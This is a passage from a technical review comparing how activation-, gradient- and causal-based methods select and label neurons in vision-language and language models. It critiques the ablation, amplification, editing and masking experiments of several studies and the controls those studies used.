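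The result for gradient × activation is harder to explain. As shown earlier, this score is the direct contribution plus an estimate of the effect through later layers, so it should share some of the built-in advantage. The two scores should often be similar in the last few layers, because little computation remains. All of Fang and colleagues' example neurons come from the last nine of GILL's 32 layers, yet gradient × activation scores 0.425 and direct contribution 0.543.

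The last few layers may change the slopes more than one would expect, or the gradients may be those of the word's probability instead of its score. The paper calls its output $y$ a probability distribution but computes it without the step that turns scores into probabilities. Comparing the two rankings within the final layer would be one way to check the implementation. If the gradients are those of the word's score at the last position, the rankings should agree almost perfectly, apart from the effect of the final normalisation.

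We can conclude little about causal and gradient methods in general from the causal and integrated-gradients scores, because, as tested, both methods disturb many neurons at once. If the output were close to linear in the activations, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would rank neurons almost the same way as gradient × activation. The drop from 0.425 for gradient × activation to 0.239 for integrated gradients suggests that scaling so many neurons together pushes the model far from its normal behaviour.

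For image neurons, segmentation gives NAM a further advantage over the gradient baseline, but raw activation doesn't use it either and still did well.

### A second comparison, with a different order

Pan and colleagues compared direct contribution with raw activation and with Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient method. They used 1,000 pictures from the SBU Captions dataset and three vision-language models. For each noun in a caption, they took the top ten neurons and compared the noun with each neuron's top ten tokens:

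| Model and measure | Raw activation | Gradient method | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, BERTScore | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| LLaVA, MoverScore | 0.664 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| LLaVA, BLEURT | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP, BERTScore | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| InstructBLIP, MoverScore | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| InstructBLIP, BLEURT | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.160 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, BERTScore | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |
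| mPLUG-Owl2, MoverScore | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.715 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, BLEURT | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.183 |

Direct contribution comes first in all nine rows, as we would expect given the circularity. Raw activation does worse than the gradient method in eight rows, which is surprising because it beat every gradient method by a wide margin in Fang and colleagues' tests. For a picture of a church, the neuron with the highest activation in LLaVA promotes punctuation marks and the digit "1", as we would expect from a neuron that is active regardless of the picture.

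I'd be wary of the BERTScore differences, which are the largest in the table.

The gradient method's BERTScore falls from 0.652 in LLaVA to 0.339 in InstructBLIP, while its other two scores barely change. Some labels contain empty strings and fragments of words, which BERTScore may handle erratically.

The two studies compare their labels with different things, which may partly explain the conflict. Pan and colleagues compare each label with a single noun, while Fang and colleagues compare it with a whole picture or caption. If a neuron selected for "church" is labelled "snow", the label would fit a picture of a church in the snow, but not the noun. This doesn't account for the punctuation neurons. The choice of models doesn't obviously explain the conflict either, because all three of Pan and colleagues' models contain Llama-family language models, and so does NExT-GPT, where raw activation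 did well. To find the cause, somebody would have to run both studies' code on the same model and pictures.

The gradient method is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Pan and colleagues compute its scores at the image patches and take each neuron's highest, but they compute direct contribution at the last position, just before the model writes the noun. Neurons there can promote the noun directly, so their vocabulary projections are more likely to contain it. Pan and colleagues also don't mention applying Schwettmann and colleagues' filter for interpretable labels. A fairer test would compute gradient × activation at the last position too.

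### Stability and specificity

Both groups also tested whether a method selects the same neurons for different pictures of the same concept. Pan and colleagues report that when neurons are ranked by direct contribution, five pictures with the same noun share more than 20% of their top 100 neurons in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the gradient method, the shares are mostly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2.

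This advantage is partly built in as well. A neuron's vocabulary projection on "horse" is the same for every picture, so only one of the two factors in its direct contribution can change, whereas both factors in gradient × activation can. A ranking that ignored the picture would score 100% on this test.

Pan and colleagues then shuffled the image patches and found that direct contribution kept more of its top neurons than the gradient method did. They counted only nouns that appeared in the captions both before and after shuffling, so the target word stayed the same. The result is therefore equally consistent with neurons that track the word the model is about to write and with neurons that recognise the object.

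Fang and colleagues report that NAM beats the baselines on stability by 16.83% on average, measured over ten runs per concept. This average includes the weak causal and integrated-gradients baselines, so we can't use it to work out how far NAM is ahead of raw activation or direct contribution.

A selection can be stable because it contains neurons that matter for everything, so both groups also tested specificity. Pan and colleagues took the top neuron for each picture and compared its direct contribution to related words with its contribution to random words. In LLaVA, the contribution averaged 3.549 for the most closely related word and 0.018 for a random one. But they defined the related words as those the neuron promotes most, so almost any neuron would pass this test. If a neuron's projections on LLaVA's 32,000 tokens were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the highest would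 still be about four standard deviations above the average.

Fang and colleagues used a better test. They selected the top 500 neurons for each concept and counted how many were important for that concept alone. NAM did best, but they reported results only for the three activation-based methods, so we can't tell whether activation selects more specific neurons than gradients or interventions do.

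It may not even be much evidence about NAM's direct-contribution half. GILL's language model has about half a million neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the average token is the top word of about ten neurons. If Fang and colleagues applied their top-word rule literally, raw activation would have determined which neurons filled most of the 500 places for a text concept.

### What a matching label is evidence for

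If a neuron's vocabulary projection matches the concept, the neuron promotes the concept's word when its activation is positive, but the caption may not depend on that neuron, as with L30.U4000. A poor match is even weaker evidence against a selection, because the caption may depend on neurons with useless labels, like the one in layer 12. Ranking the selection methods by semantic match penalises those that find such neurons.

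Researchers rarely know a neuron's correct label, but they do in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, used these neurons to compare labelling methods. Labels based on activation values were right for 99.4% of the neurons, and labels from their own method, MICLIP, were right for all of them. They then used both methods to select five units per class in an earlier layer of a CLIP model. Setting the units chosen by activation to zero lowered accuracy by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for MICLIP's. Doubling the values of the units chosen by activation lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while doubling those of MICLIP's units raised it by 1.1.

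Two methods with almost equally accurate labels selected units with very different effects. The labels and the interventions involved different layers, and the units in the CLIP model are dimensions of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. Shi and colleagues also don't include random units as a control. But the pattern would make sense if the activation method had selected units that many classes depend on, since changing them in either direction would do damage.

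A fairer test of semantic match would take the labels from a source that the selection method didn't use. For example, a researcher could select neurons by direct contribution and label them with Xu and colleagues' explainer. The control group would be neurons from the same layers with equally high vocabulary projections on "horse" but low activations on the picture. If the selected neurons' input labels mention horses more often than the control group's, the activations add information to the projection. The selected neurons would then both respond to horses and promote the word, although removing them might not change the caption.

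## What happens when the selected neurons are switched off or edited?

Researchers test whether a model depends on the selected neurons by switching them off and measuring how much performance falls, or by editing them and checking whether the output changes as intended. Both tests need a comparison with other neurons.

### Switching off the top 1%

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in vision-language models. They used each method to rank neurons on 7,000 pictures, switched off the top 1% and tested the models on 3,000 other pictures. The table shows the drop in accuracy on questions about the pictures, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy. The intact models score 65.2% (LLaVA) and 67.5% (Qwen), so a 10% drop is between 6 and 7 percentage points.

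| Selection method | Family | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | none | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| On/off entropy | activation | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Mean activation | activation | 6.8 | 22.1 |
| Direct contribution | activation | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Activation probability | activation | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Group patching | causal | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| QRNCA | gradient | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| HONES | causal and activation | 27.3 | 36.5 |

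On LLaVA, the causal and gradient methods do far more damage than any activation score. On Qwen, mean activation does slightly more damage than group patching, but the difference is only about 41 of the 3,000 questions and could be due to chance. Chance can't explain why mean activation causes a drop of 6.8% on LLaVA and 22.1% on Qwen, so how well this score identifies important neurons apparently depends on the model.

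HONES leads QRNCA by about 4 percentage points of accuracy on LLaVA and 8 on Qwen, which is too large a gap to be noise. Unlike mean activation, activation probability and on/off entropy, HONES uses the correct answers, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its method family. Direct contribution, whose labels matched the concept best in Pan and colleagues' tests, also uses the answers, but it hardly beats mean activation on LLaVA and does much worse than mean activation on Qwen.

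Direct contribution may do badly here because the target is a task rather than a concept. A neuron that promotes "horse" contributes only to the few questions whose answer is "horse", so its average contribution over 7,000 questions is small. Neurons that promote "yes" or "no" have much higher averages. We therefore can't tell from these results which method would find the neurons for horses.

Variants of HONES are a cleaner comparison because they use the same pictures and targets. When HONES skips the attention heads, which presumably leaves a ranking by direct contribution, the drops are 10.2% on LLaVA and 11.0% on Qwen. When it disrupts random heads instead of important ones, the drops are 9.7% and 13.0%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from disrupting the important heads.

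Some of the other figures look wrong. On reading text in pictures (OCR), the drops for the three activation statistics are exactly the same in LLaVA and Qwen, at 10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87%. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it also affects the averages over tasks. Wang and colleagues also repeated the test on other datasets with subsets of the selected neurons. The largest drops, 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%, are identical to those for the full HONES selection in Qwen on the original data, so it's unclear whether the findings carry over to other datasets.

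The results seem to carry over to a larger model. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the drop on questions about pictures is 24.2% with HONES, compared with 12.5% with activation probability, 5.4% with mean activation and 1.0% with random neurons. The entropy baseline does poorly in this model too, but it isn't the score that Huo and colleagues use.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that the model has stopped answering in the expected form. Wang and colleagues examined which words lost support when they switched off certain neurons. In retrieval, where the model matches captions to pictures, the neurons selected only for this task mainly promoted "Yes", "True" and "Match". A model without them might recognise everything in the picture and still get a low score.

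### Which other tasks suffer?

Wang and colleagues selected neurons for each of four tasks: OCR, captioning, retrieval and answering questions about pictures. They then grouped the neurons by the tasks they were selected for and switched off one group at a time.

Some groups of neurons mainly affect one task. Switching off the neurons selected only for OCR in LLaVA lowers OCR performance by 6.5% and slightly improves performance on the other three tasks. Switching off the group shared by picture questions and retrieval affects picture questions most, lowering performance by 10.7% in LLaVA and 26.0% in Qwen. Switching off the same number of random neurons causes drops of 0.2% and 1.3%.

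Eight of these groups together make up the full selection for picture questions, so we can compare the sum of their separate effects with the effect of switching them all off:

| Drop on picture questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the eight separate drops | 22.6% | 64.3% |
| All eight groups off together | 27.3% | 36.5% |

In LLaVA, the combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, as we would expect if some neurons compensate for the loss of others. In Qwen, it is much smaller than the sum. This can happen when a head multiplies two activations, as in the earlier example, because removing either neuron causes the full drop and removing the other adds nothing. So we can't treat the drop from removing one group as that group's share of the combined drop.

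A group's importance also depends on the pictures. Switching off one group in LLaVA, shared by picture questions, OCR and captioning, lowers captioning performance by 14.3%. When Wang and colleagues covered up any text in the pictures, the drop was only 4.4%, while the drop for the group shared by picture questions and captioning rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. A selection that is faithful for pictures containing text may therefore not be faithful for pictures without it.

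### Neurons for a culture

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to selecting neurons for a concept. It tests whether models have neurons that matter for questions about Ireland, for example, but not about other places. It uses CVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about pictures from many countries, sorted into 25 cultural groups by country and language. All the questions are in English translation, to avoid selecting neurons for a language instead of a culture.

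They used about half of the 10,374 questions to select neurons and the other half to test them. For each neuron and culture $c$, they computed $P(c)$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's recorded activation was above zero, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They then selected 1% of the neurons for each culture in several ways:

- **Activation probability** selects the neurons with the highest $P(c)$.
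- **Entropy** first keeps neurons whose activity is concentrated in few cultures, then selects those with the highest $P(c)$.
- **Mean difference** selects neurons whose $P(c)$ is furthest from their average over all cultures, in either direction.
- **ConAct**, the method they propose, assigns each neuron to the culture with the highest $P(c)$ and scores it by its lead over the runner-up.

A neuron that is active on 30% of the tokens for Ireland and on at most 12% for any other culture gets a ConAct score of 0.18 for Ireland. A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens for every culture gets a score of zero, although it would rank above the first neuron by activation probability.

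To test a selection, Zhao and colleagues switched off one culture's neurons and measured accuracy on questions about the same culture and about the others. The table shows the average change in percentage points for two of their three models:

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, same culture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, other cultures | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, same culture | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, other cultures |
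|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | +1.0 | +1.1 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Entropy | +0.6 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Mean difference | −4.6 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| ConAct | −5.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

Intervening on random neurons, which Zhao and colleagues selected once for all cultures, lowered accuracy by 0.2 points in Qwen and 0.5 in LLaVA. In the third model, Pangea-7B, intervening on ConAct's neurons for one culture lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for that culture and 0.7 for the others.

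The entropy results in LLaVA show why the test on other cultures is necessary. Switching off the neurons selected by entropy lowers performance on every other culture as much as on the target culture, so these neurons aren't specific to that culture. The same-culture drop alone would make entropy look like the best method for LLaVA, since the drop is clearly larger than with random neurons and the largest of any method.

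Accuracy can also barely change when many answers do. Switching off the activation-probability neurons in Qwen changed 17% of the answers but raised accuracy by only a point. Many wrong answers must have become right or changed to other wrong answers. Switching off random neurons changed 4.7% of the answers. With ConAct's neurons off, 12.6% of the answers changed for the culture the neurons were selected for and 4.3% for the others, about the same as with random neurons.

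Switching off neurons chosen by mean difference probably affects other cultures more than switching off those chosen by ConAct, because mean difference ignores the sign of the difference. It can select a neuron for Ireland that is unusually inactive on questions about Ireland, although switching that neuron off would mostly affect other countries.

The averages are more reliable than the results for single cultures. Most groups have 100 to 200 test questions, so a drop of 5.5 points is about 5 to 11 questions. Zhao and colleagues note that switching off the neurons for Egypt also affects questions from the Oromo group in Ethiopia, and suggest a geographical link. But 25 cultures make 600 such pairs, and some would show a large effect by chance.

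All these methods are activation-based, so the study can't rank activation, gradient and causal methods against each other. It does show that, at least in Qwen and Pangea, activations can be enough to find neurons that matter more for one culture than for others, if the score compares cultures. In LLaVA, the same-culture and other-culture drops differ by less than one point for every method.

### Removing the neurons ranked last

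We can also test a ranking by removing the neurons it places last, which should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues did this in five language models by setting rows of weight matrices to zero. They tested the models only on text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. An intact model with 8 billion parameters usually has a perplexity of around 10 or lower on ordinary text.

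These results are for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows removed. Stability is the rank correlation between rankings based on 8 and 128 text samples.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
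| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |

LLaMA's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 139,874 is worse than guessing uniformly at random. Mean activation therefore ranked many essential rows lowest. Wanda, which combines weight size with activation, did even worse, although it is the most stable of the four methods. Stability is one of the criteria on which Pan and Fang's activation-based methods did well, but here it does not indicate faithfulness.

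Integrated gradients did far better, but the model was still badly damaged, with a perplexity of 97.8. Eswar and colleagues also removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as relevance propagation had. This gave a perplexity of 459, lower than with the rows relevance propagation chose, so that method's advantage over mean activation must come from choosing better layers, not better rows within them. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, so integrated gradients does identify less important rows within a layer.

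Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by subtracting the perplexity without the bottom rows from the perplexity without the top rows. Relevance propagation scores well above integrated gradients, even though removing its bottom rows did more damage. The score depends almost entirely on the perplexity without the top rows, and the difference between 1 million and 8 million hardly matters because the model is worse than random guessing at either value. The ratio of the two perplexities is more informative. It is about 7 for mean activation, 10,000 for relevance propagation and 14,000 for integrated gradients.

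These findings transfer only in part to labelling neurons in a multimodal model. The tests used only text, and their target was text prediction in general. The rows come from both attention and feed-forward blocks, whose typical activations may differ a lot, so ranking all rows together by mean activation could remove nearly everything from one part. This would matter less when ranking feed-forward neurons alone. Eswar and colleagues also didn't test direct contribution, and labelling requires the top of the ranking to be right rather than the bottom.

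### Amplifying neurons instead

If a model uses certain neurons for a task, adjusting their strength should be able to improve its performance on that task. Wang and colleagues gave each neuron in a task's most important shared group a scaling factor, trained the factors on 2,000 pictures and left all other weights unchanged. LLaVA's accuracy on picture questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3%, compared with 65.3% when they trained factors for random neurons. Qwen's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.1%, compared with 67.6% for random neurons.

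The neurons HONES selects are therefore more useful for steering than random ones. But the experiment doesn't include neurons selected by QRNCA, group patching or mean activation, so we can't use it to determine which method finds the best neurons to adjust.

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, amplified neurons for emotions in models that repeat a spoken sentence in, for example, an angry voice. They recorded activations only from successful attempts, in which a separate model recognised the emotion and the wording stayed nearly the same. As in the culture study, selecting neurons by mean difference or by the lead over the runner-up worked much better than by activation probability or entropy. The two studies share a first author and most of their methods, so they aren't fully independent.

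On average, listeners preferred the amplified version in 62% of comparisons. Stronger amplification badly distorted the wording, which an emotion score alone would not have shown.

### An edit that favours large activations

Fang and colleagues tested their method, NAM, by editing pictures. They wanted GILL to draw a girl instead of a boy, for example, by changing the output weights of the selected image neurons. The smaller the change needed, the better they considered the selection. Their table gives its size for three edits:

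| Selection method | Boy to girl | Dog to cat | Cantaloupe to apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with noise | 0.726 | 0.601 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.625 | 0.540 | 0.360 |
| Plain gradient | 0.471 | 0.458 | 0.357 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.401 |
| Raw activation | 0.390 | 0.259 | 0.328 |
| Direct contribution | 0.362 | 0.288 | 0.324 |
| NAM | 0.350 | 0.255 | 0.316 |

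Fang and colleagues write that NAM needs 40.2% less change than the baselines on average and nearly 15% less than the best baseline. For the three edits in the table, the corresponding reductions are about 29% and 2.4%.

A bigger problem is that the test favours neurons with large activations, whatever they do. Let $h^L$ be the last hidden state for the boy and $\hat h^L$ the one for the girl. The edit adds a vector $\Delta w_k$ to the output weights of each neuron in the selected set $S$, so that together they turn one hidden state into the other:

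$$\sum_{k \in S} a_k\,\Delta w_k = \hat h^L - h^L$$

Many edits satisfy this equation. Fang and colleagues add a penalty that they describe as limiting the size of the edit. The smallest edit that satisfies the equation exactly is

$$\Delta w_k = \frac{a_k}{\sum_{j \in S} a_j^2}\,\big(\hat h^L - h^L\big)$$

and its total size, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat h^L - h^L \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in S} a_j^2}}$$

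The numerator is the same for every selection method, so the size of the edit depends only on the activations of the selected neurons. If the distance between the two hidden states is 1, two neurons with activations of 3 and 4 need an edit of size 1/5, or 0.2, while two neurons with activations of 0.6 and 0.8 need an edit of size 1. The first pair does better by this measure even if it responds to punctuation and the second pair responds to boys.

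The original output weights don't appear in the formula either, so it makes no difference what the neurons contributed before the edit. Any active neuron can carry the new vector. The formula also assumes that this vector reaches the last layer unchanged.

If this bias were the only factor, raw activation would always need the smallest edit for a given number of neurons with positive activations. In the table it never does, and for the boy it needs clearly more than direct contribution. Fang and colleagues may have selected neurons over several pictures, and they adjusted the baselines' edits until the results looked similar instead of solving the equation exactly. Their penalty, read literally, also applies to the sum of the changes instead of to each change. The bias is therefore only a tendency, but it is consistent with the table, where all three activation-based methods need smaller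 edits than the causal and gradient methods in every column.

A better test would check what the edit does to other pictures. If the selected neurons have activations $a'_k$ when GILL draws a ship, the edit changes the ship's hidden state by

$$\frac{\sum_{k \in S} a_k\,a'_k}{\sum_{k \in S} a_k^2}\,\big(\hat h^L - h^L\big)$$

If the selected neurons are equally active for both pictures, the fraction is 1 and the ship gets the full shift from boy to girl. If they are inactive for the ship, the fraction is 0 and the ship gets no shift. A very small edit to the selected neurons can therefore still spoil all the other pictures. Fang and colleagues report no measurements of such side effects and no comparison with random neurons.

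### Controls for masking experiments

The table shows which controls four of these studies used:

| Control | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues on cultures | Eswar and colleagues | Fang and colleagues on editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs not used for selection | yes | yes | yes | not reported |
| Same number of random neurons | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Random neurons from the same layers | no | no | yes | no |
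| Random neurons with equally large contributions | no | no | no | no |
| Effects on other tasks or concepts | for groups of neurons | yes | for refusal | no |
| Several cut-offs | no | no | yes | no |

Masking can put the model in an unnatural state, but Eswar and colleagues argue that removing the top-ranked neurons causes the same general disruption as removing the bottom-ranked ones, so it cancels out when they compare the two. It cancels out only if both disruptions are equally large. Setting a neuron to zero removes the vector $a_k w_k$ from the residual stream, and this vector tends to be longer for neurons with high activations.

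The control neurons should therefore match the selected ones in layer and in the length of that vector. The size of the disturbance could explain the 22.1% drop in Qwen for neurons selected by mean activation. If random neurons with equally long vectors caused a similar drop, the size of the disturbance would be responsible. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero would reduce the disturbance.

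Neurons that matter for many outputs can also pass a test against matched random neurons. To show that the selected neurons are specific to "horse", we would also need to measure the effect on "cow", "bike" and the grammar of the caption. The culture study does the equivalent by testing each selection on all the other cultures.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, since a model may hardly change when we switch off neurons it normally uses. Redundancy also means two different selections can both work. Eswar and colleagues made models refuse harmful requests by removing rows selected with either integrated gradients or relevance propagation, although the two lists had few rows in common. Removing random rows from the same layers didn't have this effect. The researchers therefore call a selection faithful if removing it has the intended effect and removing matched random rows doesn't, but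 they don't claim it is the only such set.

Keeping the selected neurons and replacing everything else can reveal what redundancy hides. Arora and colleagues use this test to compare attribution methods in text models. They keep the top $k$ components, give all others their values from a counterfactual input and measure how far the original answer leads the alternative. If $D_k$ is that lead, the score is

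$$\frac{D_k - D_0}{D_{\text{all}} - D_0}$$

Suppose "horse" leads "bike" by 5 points in the normal run and trails by 5 when every component takes its value from the bike picture. If keeping the top 1,000 neurons gives "horse" a lead of 2, that recovers 7 of the 10 points, so the score is 0.7. If two neurons can each produce the same effect alone, keeping either one raises the score.

Arora and colleagues repeat the test at cut-offs from 0.1% to 100% and average the results. This average needs a random baseline too. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because the lead returns once the selection includes nearly everything. Large selections dominate the average, so Arora and colleagues also use a second measure that gives small selections more weight and is more relevant to labelling.
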